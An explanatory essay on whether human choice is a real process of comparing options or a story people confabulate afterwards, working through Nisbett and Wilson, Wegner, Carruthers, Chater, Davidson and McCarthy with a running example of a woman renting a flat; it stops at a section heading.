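# Is choice part of how decisions are made, or a story told about them afterwards?

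## What is being asked when someone asks whether choice is real?

Debates about whether choice is real concern the relation between how people come to act and how they describe it afterwards. For example, a woman views two flats, both of which she can afford, and rents flat A instead of flat B. When a friend asks why, she says that A is quieter. Most listeners would accept this answer and assume that she had two options, compared them, and chose A because it was quieter.

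This reaction assumes that people's reasons and conscious intentions tend to make a real difference to how they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* describes that assumption as part of common sense, but experimenters have challenged it for about fifty years. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people arrive at their reasons by interpreting themselves. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported in 1985 that a characteristic brain signal precedes the conscious urge to move, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner later argued that conscious intentions preview actions but do not cause them. These challenges apply to different parts of the woman's story, so it helps to separate those parts first.

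### Four things that could be at issue

Something happened between the viewings and the signature that led to flat A. It was presumably a process in her brain, spread over some days and aided by a floor plan and a rent calculation. Whether that process involved any comparison is a question about mechanism, and her own opinion doesn't settle it.

She also had an experience of selecting, because B felt open to her until she signed. Hornsby (1998), in *Agents' experience and knowledge*, suggests that this "experience of freedom", or sense of alternative possibilities, may need to be noted separately from the plainer experience of doing things, which any conscious creature that acts might have.

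When she says "Because it's quieter," she is making a claim about the flats and, less obviously, claiming that the quiet is what moved her. Finally, her friend's question is part of a wider practice in which people ask one another for reasons, expect an answer, and tend to think a little less of someone who has none.

These do not always occur together. She might have compared the flats carefully and remember no moment at which she chose. She might have felt vividly that she was choosing when the order of the viewings had already determined the outcome. Her sentence might be false because she compared the flats on grounds other than noise. If friends stopped asking, perhaps nothing would change in how she got to flat A. But someone who expects the question may look for a flat that she can defend, and then the practice of asking affects how she decides.

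### Decisions and choices

A decision, in the broadest sense, is any process that takes a system from several possible outputs to one. Philosophers of action often mean something narrower, the forming of an intention. In a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele holds that people usually form such an intention while already intending to settle a practical question, such as which flat to rent. The broad sense assumes less, because it requires only that the woman began with two possible flats and ended with one, whatever else turns out to be true of her.

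A choice is a decision in which the system represents alternatives and settles on one because of how it evaluates them. This requires much more than a decision alone. A thermostat, for example, has two possible outputs, on and off, and it makes a decision when it switches the heating on because the room has cooled below the set temperature. It registers the current temperature, but it doesn't represent what the room would be like an hour later with the heating left off. The person who set the dial, not the thermostat, ranked the warm room above the cold one.

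In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), the computer scientist John McCarthy draws much the same line. He separates systems that run on situation-action rules, where features of the present situation directly fix the response, from systems that work out the consequences of several actions and take the one whose consequences they prefer. He calls the second capacity a simple kind of free will, and it is close to "choice" in the sense just defined. His example of a reflex is the blink. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye avoids an injury without weighing anything. An animal uses the second capacity when it stops in front of some bushes, weighs the risk of a scratched eye against whatever lies on the other side, and then goes in or stays out. McCarthy thought that very few animals ever do this, and that people do it less than they suppose, since much of the point of practice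 is to replace comparison with an immediate response. If the woman had already rented thirty flats, she might take the next one with almost no comparison.

A chess program meets this definition of choice. It usually lists the available moves, calculates what could follow from each, scores the results and plays the move with the best score. It therefore represents alternatives and selects one because of how it evaluates them. McCarthy accepted this, and added that the programs he knew were not conscious of having this capacity.

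We can't tell from a system's outward behaviour whether it chooses. McCarthy points out that noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table. This program would play exactly like one that looks ahead, but without comparing any moves. Ken Thompson built chess programs of this type for endgames with five or fewer pieces on the board. Similarly, the signed lease shows which flat the woman took, but not how she came to take it.

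Behaviour can still be evidence of structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right and a prize drops through six baffles, which send it either to the ape or to a rival. The baffles can be arranged in 64 ways. If the ape trained on 32 arrangements and then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape was following the prize in its mind and predicting where each push would lead. A clever learner might instead have found a shortcut in the first 32, but testing whether a system can handle options it has not met before would still give some evidence of how it decides.

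The "because" in the definition of choice has to mean a particular kind of causing, since a preference can cause an outcome that the person did not choose. Suppose the woman ranks A above B, and is so excited to have found a favourite that her hand slips on the agent's website and she accepts A by accident. She represented both flats, preferred A, and ended up with A because of that preference, but she did not choose it at that moment. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as the most serious and persistent difficulty for theories that explain action by its mental causes. Those theories, like the definition of choice, must specify the right kind of causing without already assuming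 the notion of control.

Philosophers disagree about whether choosing also requires experience. Those who think it does will say that the chess program only imitates choosing. McCarthy treated awareness of one's choices, and the ability to report them, as further capacities that a system may have in addition to the basic one. In ordinary talk, "choosing" often means something richer, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes as resolving by reflection what one is to do. The woman at her kitchen table with two floor plans is doing this. The definition leaves open whether the felt side of this activity is part of choosing or only accompanies it in human beings.

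### Agency, and the reason that did the work

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own goals and representations. It is wider than choice, since the woman exercises it even when she walks to the viewing by her habitual route without comparing any options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes several levels, from involuntary behaviour through goal-directed activity (such as a spider's) and intentional action to the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. Some theorists require less for agency than the definition here does. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as minimal agents because a bacterium keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings, which it can do without representing a goal. Their criterion, which includes maintaining a metabolism, excludes all existing artificial systems. Much of the disagreement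 over what counts as an agent may therefore arise because people have different capacities in mind.

Reasons need similar sorting. The fact that A is quieter counts in favour of renting it, whether or not the woman ever thought about noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls this kind of consideration a normative reason and contrasts it with a motivating reason, the consideration in light of which someone acts. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* notes that T. M. Scanlon calls the latter an "operative reason". His term is more useful when the question is which consideration in fact moved someone to act, as opposed to merely justifying the act. Some facts also explain an act without being anybody's reason for it. If the woman was tired and hungry when she viewed B, that may help explain why she took A, though she never counted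 it as a point against B.

The distinction matters because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose that A also has the more fashionable address. The woman knows this, and she knows that A is quieter. Either reason would justify renting it, but she may have rented it only for the address. Davidson made this observation in 1963 and concluded that the reason she acted on differs from the one she merely had because it caused her to act, a view that still shapes the field. If he is right, "because it's quieter" is partly a causal claim, and it is false if the quiet didn't influence her decision. One could test it by asking what she would have done if B had been the quiet one and everything else had been the same. The test is rough, since the address alone might have been enough even if the quiet did influence her, but it shows what kind of fact the claim is about.

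### How she could know, and how she could be wrong

The woman might know which consideration moved her by introspection, which means learning about one's own mental processes in a way that an outside observer can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), few contemporary philosophers would call a process introspection unless it yields judgements only about one's own mind, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Someone who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned something about her mind, but hardly by introspection.

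The last of those conditions is hard for explanations of decisions to meet. If the friend asks a week after the signing, introspection can give the woman at most a present memory of having cared about the noise. She may also recall that she has always slept badly near traffic and conclude that the noise must have decided it. Her friend could have reasoned the same way from the same facts. The conclusion may well be true, so a correct answer does not show that she found it by introspection.

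Her explanation can also be wrong in more than one way. Perhaps she viewed A on a Sunday, when the road works outside had stopped, and it is in fact the noisier flat. Then she is mistaken about the flat but may be right about why she chose it. She may know that she wanted the address but be embarrassed to admit it, in which case she is lying. Or she may honestly believe that the noise influenced her when it didn't. This is confabulation, which means giving a false explanation while believing it. Neurologists introduced the term in the early 1900s for false memories that their patients reported in good faith. Researchers have since extended it to healthy people who misreport why they did something, but they have not agreed on a single definition.

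A woman who confabulates about her reason may still have chosen. She may have compared the two flats by address, taken A for its address, and forgotten this by the time her friend asked. Showing that she did not choose would require evidence about the comparison itself.

### Why determinism is a separate question

Readers who know the free will debate may suspect that this is the old problem of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be real. Two camps disagree, as Dennett summarizes in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*. Hard determinists accept determinism and reject free will, while libertarians keep free will and reject determinism, at least for human action.

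Whether the woman chose, in the sense defined above, does not wait on the outcome. McCarthy's account makes this plain, because he wrote it out as a rule. For an agent in situation *s* with two available actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

Here Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation the agent expects to follow from doing *a*, described in far less detail than a full state of the world. The rule is deterministic because the expectations and preferences together allow only one action. Yet to apply it, the agent must work out a result for both actions, including the one that will never happen. The agent therefore uses a theory with branching futures, although the decision process itself has only one future. On this account, "the woman could have rented B" means that B was among the options whose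 consequences she worked out. This also explains an otherwise puzzling way of speaking. She struck a third flat, above a nightclub, off the list at once, and she might say that she could have taken it but really couldn't.

Chance does not supply a comparison. Suppose the woman uses a radioactive source to settle the matter, taking A if it emits a particle within the next minute and B if it does not. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing beforehand fixes the result. She has chosen to use the device, but nothing in it has compared the flats or chosen between them. A process can still be a comparison if it involves a little chance; McCarthy remarks that the results in his rule could be probabilistic without changing the nature of the thing.

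Some libertarians will object that this leaves out the source of agency, which they take to be a power to initiate action that no chain of mental causes can capture. To them, a rule that mechanically selects the preferred option looks like the absence of freedom. That may be a good objection to calling McCarthy's rule free will, but it is a weaker one to the claim that the woman compared two flats and took one because of how they compared, which a libertarian can accept. McCarthy himself left praise and blame aside because they need more structure than his rule contains.

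Most people in the field give one of two answers to the question of choice. The narrative view holds that choosing and having reasons are part of the explanation of a decision, not part of the process that made it. On this view, the woman formed her account of choosing A for its quiet after something else had selected A, and largely for the benefit of people like her friend. The view combines four separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

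On the functional view, choosing is a real process of representing and evaluating alternatives, and deterministic parts can carry it out. So whether the woman chose flat A depends on what went on in her before she signed, regardless of how well she explains it later.

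## What does the view that choice is a story told afterwards claim?

The narrative view consists of four claims, listed here from mildest to most drastic. Each could be true even if the next is false. How far the woman who rented flat A can still be said to have chosen it depends on which of them one accepts.

The report claim is that the reasons people state are often not the causes of what they did. Suppose the woman took A for its fashionable address but sincerely tells her friend that she took it for the quiet. Her report is false, but she may still have sat at the kitchen table, felt herself settle on A, and signed the lease because of that experience.

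If so, the feeling claim is wrong about her, because it holds that the experience of deciding does not cause the act. The claim would be right if her brain had finished the comparison before she felt anything, and would have got her to the agent's office even without the feeling. Even then, the comparison might have drawn on a list of points she wrote for herself, with noise at the top, and she might have written the same list even if nobody was ever going to ask for her reasons.

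The social claim that reasons exist mainly to justify conduct to others would then be false of her. But even if she would never have put "it's quieter" into words without a friend to explain herself to, she could still have imagined waking up in each flat and taken A because she liked the thought of it better, which is enough to count as a choice.

The elimination claim is that nothing in the decision process corresponds to the word "choice". For this to be true of the woman, she must have ended up with A without any comparison of the options. This could happen, for example, if the agent sent the form for A first and she signs whatever form reaches her first. For the claim to be true of people in general, all their decisions would have to be made without comparison.

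The claims are ordered by how much of the ordinary picture of choice each would remove. The order is not a chain of logical implication, because someone could accept the social claim and still think the feeling of deciding moves people to act.

### Self-knowledge as interpretation

The social psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, published in 1967 and restated in 1972, gave the report claim an early basis. Bem proposed that people learn what their attitudes are partly by observing what they do. A man unsure whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it, and his wife could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Bem thought people are in the position of an outside observer like the wife only to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. If the woman remembers little about how she compared the flats, she may reason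 backwards from the lease to a love of quiet, but Bem's theory doesn't imply that she made no comparison.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers drops Bem's condition for judgements, desires and decisions. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argued that people know their own attitudes by using the same capacity they use to read other minds. He summarizes the theory he developed from this in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011). In this theory, a single "mindreading" faculty attributes thoughts to oneself and to other people, and it works only from sensory evidence. In one's own case that evidence includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can observe. So when the woman hears herself think "A is quieter, I'll take it", she has to interpret the sentence, much as her friend would if she said it aloud. She doesn't notice herself interpreting because,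 Carruthers suggests, the faculty relies on a built-in rule that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and so it stops at the first plausible interpretation.

His main illustration comes from experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views. Students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. Some sign a statement that they are writing freely, while the experimenter leads others to feel that they have little choice. Afterwards, only the students who believe they wrote freely report weaker opposition to the rise, or even support for it, although their essays are typically no better argued than the others'. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, students call it unimportant, although they rated it as important weeks before, and then report the same opposition as before.

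Carruthers thinks these students probably did not change their minds before answering, because their reported beliefs shift only when they get the chance to express them. They also do not seem to be lying, because lying should make them feel worse, and they feel better. He concludes that they have no direct access even to a belief that the question should have brought to mind.

A commentator who replied to Carruthers on the same website accepted that such studies make self-knowledge look far from certain, but pointed out that they don't show it to be as unreliable as knowledge of other people, which would require comparing the two error rates. The commentator also raised a puzzle about inner speech. If the woman infers her beliefs from the sentences she hears in her head, she needs grounds for thinking she usually believes those sentences, and it's hard to see how she could have checked this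 without some other access to her beliefs.

Carruthers allows that people's reports of their attitudes may be generally reliable. But the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2009), in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory*, reads him as suggesting that all self-explanations are confabulatory, and agrees. That changes "often" in the report claim to "always", which is much harder to defend, because an interpretation based on good evidence will sometimes be correct.

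Carruthers also concludes that there is "no such thing as conscious agency", which is close to the feeling claim. But he does not accept the elimination claim. In explaining the essay experiments, he assumes that the students have real beliefs about tuition fees and that their answers contradict those beliefs.

### The feeling of deciding

Daniel Wegner made the best-known case for the feeling claim in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He asks readers to imagine that they always think of a particular tree branch moving just before the wind moves it. They would soon feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner proposes that people feel they will their own actions because they similarly infer that their thoughts cause them. The feeling arises when a thought comes shortly before an action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. In his account, unconscious processes produce both the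 thought and the action, and the thought previews the action without causing it.

Wegner supported the theory with experiments and clinical cases in which people acted without feeling that they were acting, or felt that they had done something they had not done. His claim is more limited than the title of his book suggests, because he distinguishes the experience of will from the actual causal relation between a person's thoughts and actions, and he accepts that the two often match. The psychiatrist George Ainslie made a similar point against him by remarking that the moon illusion, which makes the moon look larger near the horizon, does not make the moon illusory. If Wegner is right, the woman's sense of having decided on A is an inference about what went on in her. She may still have compared the flats, because the unconscious processes that he says cause the action could include a comparison.

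In a more recent defence, *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) propose that people learn the feeling of free will much as B. F. Skinner's pigeons learned their habits. In 1948 Skinner described hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Each bird began to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, such as turning round or swinging its head. On Kansala and colleagues' account, activity in the brain areas that prepare a movement comes just before activity in those that carry it out, and circuits that use the chemical messenger dopamine reinforce the pairing. The person then comes to treat the experience of choosing as the cause of the movement. Kansala and colleagues compare this to seeing lightning before hearing thunder and concluding that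 the flash caused the bang, when an electrical discharge caused both.

The paper openly assumes determinism without arguing for it. But the analogy with the pigeons needs more than determinism. The birds' movements were superstitious because the food would have come anyway. For the woman's sense of deciding to be superstitious in the same way, she would have to end up in flat A whatever she consciously intended. Determinism doesn't imply this, since the past could determine that she rents A by determining that she consciously decides to. The paper also cites studies in which brain activity predicts an action before the person is aware of deciding, and its case against conscious causes depends far more on those studies than on the assumption of determinism.

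### Reasons for other people, and minds without depths

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are the main defenders of the social claim. They argue that people produce reasons chiefly to justify themselves and to persuade others. Wegner leans toward this view when he suggests that previews of action are useful because people can tell one another what they are about to do. Both positions are consistent with people comparing options when they decide.

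Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, comes closest to the elimination claim. Collins, in *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, quotes him as writing that nobody has ever been "guided by inner beliefs or desires", any more than evil spirits have possessed anyone. Blackmore and Troscianko (2019) explain in their review of *The Mind is Flat* that he rejects unconscious motives and wishes as well as conscious ones. He builds on the theory that rich visual experience is a "grand illusion", which began with the finding that people can miss large changes to a picture if the changes happen during a blink. People feel they see the whole scene in detail, but they take in very little of it at a time. Chater thinks they are similarly wrong to feel that they have a store of beliefs and motives behind their momentary thoughts.

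Chater argues that the brain improvises instead of drawing on that store. It makes up each thought as it is needed and tries to keep it consistent with earlier thoughts and actions, as judges decide new cases by reinterpreting old ones. In Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths*, he adds that past experiences build on one another and leave habits of thought that are hard to break.

Suppose Chater is right that the woman had no standing preference for quiet and improvised one at the kitchen table from her memories of earlier flats. If she then took A because of that preference, she still made a choice, since a choice requires an evaluation, but not a long-held one. Chater's own comparison suggests this too, because a judge who consults earlier cases before ruling is weighing one outcome against another. His argument casts much more doubt on "I've always wanted somewhere quiet" than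 on "I took A because it seemed quieter". To establish the elimination claim, he would also have to show that people improvise their evaluations only after acting, or that the evaluations never affect what they do.

### Dennett's narrative self

Daniel Dennett's description of the self as a "centre of narrative gravity" may seem to support the narrative view. A chair's centre of gravity is a point that physicists calculate to predict, for example, when the chair will tip over. It isn't a part that someone could find by cutting the chair open. Dennett thought of the self as a similar abstraction, the point around which the stories that people tell about themselves, and that others tell about them, fit together. On this account, the woman's brain contains no inner person who chooses.

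Dennett did not conclude that choice is unreal. In *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he argued that people really deliberate and control themselves, and that brains made entirely of mechanisms can do this. He also held that we can properly describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour well. He called this approach the intentional stance.

Dennett's narrative account of the self even weakens one argument for the feeling claim. Wegner had written that we inhabit an extraordinarily complicated machine, and Dennett asked in a commentary who this "we" could be. If there is no separate self in the brain that learns of decisions afterwards, then the woman herself compared the flats, though unconsciously. Kansala and colleagues object to this kind of argument because most people do not identify with their spinal cord or hypothalamus, although both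 contribute to what they do. But the comparison drew on her memory of the street and on how much she minds traffic, so it seems more her own than a spinal reflex does.

### Davidson's "because"

The report claim depends on what "because" means in "because it's quieter". When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". Davidson's opponents denied that this sentence identifies a cause of the kneeling.

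Davidson's argument starts from a case like the woman's, if she knew that A had both advantages but rented it only for the address. We could list every reason she had, and add that she did what they favoured, without identifying which of them she acted on. An account of "because" has to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

*Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, a set of university notes on the paper, mentions some non-causal proposals, in which giving a reason means describing the action, putting it in context or placing it in a pattern. But both of the woman's reasons pass these tests, since wanting quiet and wanting the address each make sense of renting A. Davidson argued that the difference between them is that one caused her to act and the other didn't. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements (2013)* summarizes his conclusion that a mental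 event or state causes the bodily movement, and that explanations that give the agent's reasons are therefore causal explanations.

Davidson's opponents had objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting quiet with renting quiet flats. He answered that people can know that a stone broke a window without being able to state the law involved. His argument is more a challenge than a proof, since someone might find a non-causal relation that separates the two reasons equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers still explain action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent, but the causal view remains dominant.

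A defender of the narrative view can accept Davidson's argument and reply that he showed only what people claim when they give a reason, not how often they are right. The woman makes a causal claim, but it could be false, and so could most claims of its kind. This reply works as a defence of the report claim.

It also commits the defender to the causal reading. If a reason only had to make sense of the act, the quiet would explain the rental as well as the address does, and nobody could say that the woman had confabulated. Her history could perhaps decide between the two explanations, but it would do so as evidence of what moves her, which is again a question about causes. For example, if she had lived happily above a bar for ten years, the address would look like the better explanation. A bolder defender might deny that there is any fact about which reason moved her. Her answer would then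 not be false, and there would be no false explanations of this kind for researchers to study.

### What a false reason presupposes

If the woman's reason is confabulated, the quiet did not lead her to rent A. Something else must then explain how she came to rent it, even if nobody knows what. The explanation may be another reason, such as the address, in which case her false report does not support the elimination claim.

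The explanation need not cite a reason, however. Perhaps she took A because she saw it second. The order of the viewings was not a reason to prefer A, and she would be surprised to hear that it mattered. It could have mattered in two ways. She may have remembered A's rooms more clearly and so rated it more highly when she compared the flats, or she may simply accept the last flat she sees. She would have made no choice only in the second case, and we could not tell which case was hers from an effect of viewing order by itself.

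An explanation in terms of neurons raises the same issue. A neuroscientist could give a complete account of the activity in her brain without mentioning quiet or addresses. That account would rule out a comparison only if none of the activity represented or evaluated the two flats. Otherwise, it might describe her comparison in other terms, as an engineer can describe a chess program's search as a series of voltages.

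So calling a reason confabulated assumes that there is a true causal explanation, which may or may not cite a reason. False reports are not enough to support the elimination claim, which also requires that the true explanations never include an evaluation of alternatives. But Carruthers's own explanation of the essay experiments includes one. He thinks the students feel bad because it seems to them that they freely did something harmful. When they get the questionnaire, they rehearse several possible answers, respond emotionally to each, and select the one that feels right because it makes their conduct look less bad. They are wrong about what they believe, and they don't know why they answered as they did. Still, if Carruthers is right about the process, they chose what to say, since they represented alternative answers and settled on one because of how they evaluated it.

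## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

Experiments can test how often people are wrong about their own reasons. The debate still starts from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead to a choice like theirs and report that. If they are right, the woman who tells her friend she rented flat A for its quiet is drawing on her idea of why people in general rent flats.

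### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident. They had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of garments on display, and noticed instead that position affected people's judgments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in shops which of several items was the best quality. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings.

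In both studies people favoured the items on the right, and they picked the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that a place on a table, unlike knit, weave or sheerness, does not sound like a reason for liking stockings.

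They found the same pattern with a different kind of response. They had 81 psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and then asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

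Some of those answers were probably true. If 10 per cent of students say "Tide" without having seen the pair, about half of those who said it after seeing the pair would have said it anyway. For the other half, the mother's detergent and the word pair could both have been causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept this, and also that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They add that they picked situations they expected people to be wrong about, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. So the experiments show that people can overlook a real influence within seconds of being affected by it, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

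### Readers who did no better than outsiders

Mistakes alone don't show how people arrive at explanations of their choices, so Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with outsiders who had only heard the situation described. If participants can look inward and find what influenced them, they should explain their choices more accurately than outsiders do. If both groups rely on the same general beliefs about what causes what, they should give the same answers, including the same mistakes.

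Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. They had women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. They varied five factors independently: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate each factor's actual average effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had been exposed to it with those of readers who had not. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, said how much, for instance, a person's good looks would affect their liking for her.

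The readers and the observers gave almost the same answers. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.77 for flexibility to 0.99 for intelligence. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Both groups were also right about the effects on the intelligence ratings, with correlations to the actual effects of 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the observers. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were only weakly related to the actual effects (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), and the observers did about as badly.

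Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories of what causes behaviour. These theories work well for intelligence because the culture is fairly clear about what counts as a sign of it. They suggest that someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked only that this one wasn't full of people he disliked. They also proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than an observer's.

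The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies relied on inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. One weakness of the design is that no reader rated the applicant both with and without the spilled coffee, so nobody measured how the coffee affected any particular reader. Each correlation compares only group averages, across just five factors. Suppose the coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like the applicant less by the same amount, and both said so. The average effect would be zero, and an observer who predicted no effect would seem as well informed as the two readers, even though each reader was right about themselves.

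Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" they said people cannot report. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know a great deal about the contents of their minds, including what they are attending to, how they evaluate things and what they plan. They mention an acquaintance who said he had retrieved his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. They count that thought as an intermediate result, not as part of the process. But if anything a person can report counts as a "content" because they can report it, then the claim that people can't report processes is true by definition. The woman's thought that A was quieter and her preference for A for that reason would both be contents, and her friend is asking about those.

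Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the comparison with observers is a confounded test, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. The woman may remember that the noise decided it, while her friend guesses the same thing. In the job-applicant study, the observers were so accurate about intelligence that the readers had almost no room to do better. The objection is weaker for the other three ratings, where the readers made the same mistakes as the observers, who had never opened the file. That would be odd if the readers had been remembering what influenced them.

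### How position can work through a reason

Position may have affected how the shoppers compared the stockings, just as the order of the viewings may have affected how the woman compared the flats. Suppose the last pair feels sheerer to a shopper only because she handled it last. She picks it because it feels sheerer, and says so. She is right about the reason she acted on, even though she doesn't know why the pair felt sheerer. In this case position caused her to have that reason, so its effect is compatible with the explanation she gave.

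Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a test of awareness has to ask about whatever actually drove the behaviour, and that asking shoppers about position may not do this. The shoppers might have worked along the table from left to right with a rule such as "if this one is as good as the last, go with this one". When the pairs are identical, that rule favours the right-hand end, even though the shopper never considers position itself. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested a similar explanation, that people who are shopping around tend to hold off choosing the first things they see.

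If the last pair felt sheerer, "it's sheerer" truly reports why the shopper chose it. If she found no difference and followed the rule, it is a confabulation, and the accurate answer would have been that the pairs were all alike and she took the last. In both cases she compared the pairs before settling on one, so she made a choice. Researchers could try to tell the two cases apart by having shoppers rate each pair as they handle it, since the ratings should rise from left to right only if position changes how good the stockings seem.

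A commentator on Newell and Shanks asks, though, why none of the shoppers mentioned the rule if they were using it, and answers that the experiment makes people likely to confabulate. No pair was better than another, so any feature a shopper named was bound to be wrong. The commentator compares this to testing colour vision in near darkness and concluding that people are terrible at it. People might introspect well when there is a reason to find, and fall back on theories about themselves when there isn't. The commentator admits that this would be hard to test, because the researcher would need to know the person's reason independently.

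*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking case make two mistakes. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its target should be the process itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on what one did. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that their order was affecting the comparison, just as someone can feel angry without knowing that hunger has made her irritable.

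This is a better defense of introspection than of the reasons people give. When the shopper says "I picked it because it was sheerer", she is describing more than what passed through her mind. If Davidson was right about "because", she is also claiming that the sheerness moved her to pick it. She can observe her own deliberation very well and still be wrong about what moved her.

### What people can report

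Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it at all. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of those conditions. People can report what they are attending to, which is held for a few moments in short-term memory. If they think aloud during a task, they put this information into words as it comes. If someone asks them soon afterwards, they can still retrieve some of it. But if the question is about something they never attended to, they have nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think many of the inaccurate reports in the literature come from such questions.

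Both sides cite Norman Maier's pendulum problem. In 1931 Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them reported using the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out, as others often overlook, that the people who didn't mention the hint were those to whom the solution came in a single step. They think these people had the hint in mind too briefly to remember it.

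Some evidence here supports Nisbett and Wilson. Before giving the real hint, a swinging cord, Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them later said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not. A fleeting memory may explain why they left out the real hint, but not why they credited the wrong one. A better explanation is that they inferred it had helped because it looked like a plausible hint. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, since people who have lost the memory have to infer.

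Their theory also predicts that practice makes reports worse, because a practised process leaves no intermediate steps in memory. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple order. When an anagram had two solutions, they tended to pick the one that fitted the pattern, but they did not report noticing a pattern. People did notice when the experimenters used a more complicated order. A woman renting her thirty-first flat might have much less to tell her friend about her choice than a woman renting her first.

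When people pay attention to what they are doing, their reports can match their behaviour closely. In conditioning experiments by the psychologist DeNike, people wrote down their thoughts about the task as they went along. Their behaviour changed on the same trial in which they first wrote down a correct guess about what earned a reward.

Nisbett and Wilson didn't claim that accurate reports were impossible. To show that, they wrote, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a process, alert them to pay attention to it and coach them in how to describe it. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, notes that his method does all three. His participants go about their day until a beep sounds, and then describe what they were experiencing at that moment, which can take half an hour. But Hurlburt deliberately doesn't ask why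 they were having the experience. If the beep had sounded while the woman was picturing the bedroom in flat A, she might have described the picture very accurately without knowing whether it affected which flat she took.

### A hundred choices between homes

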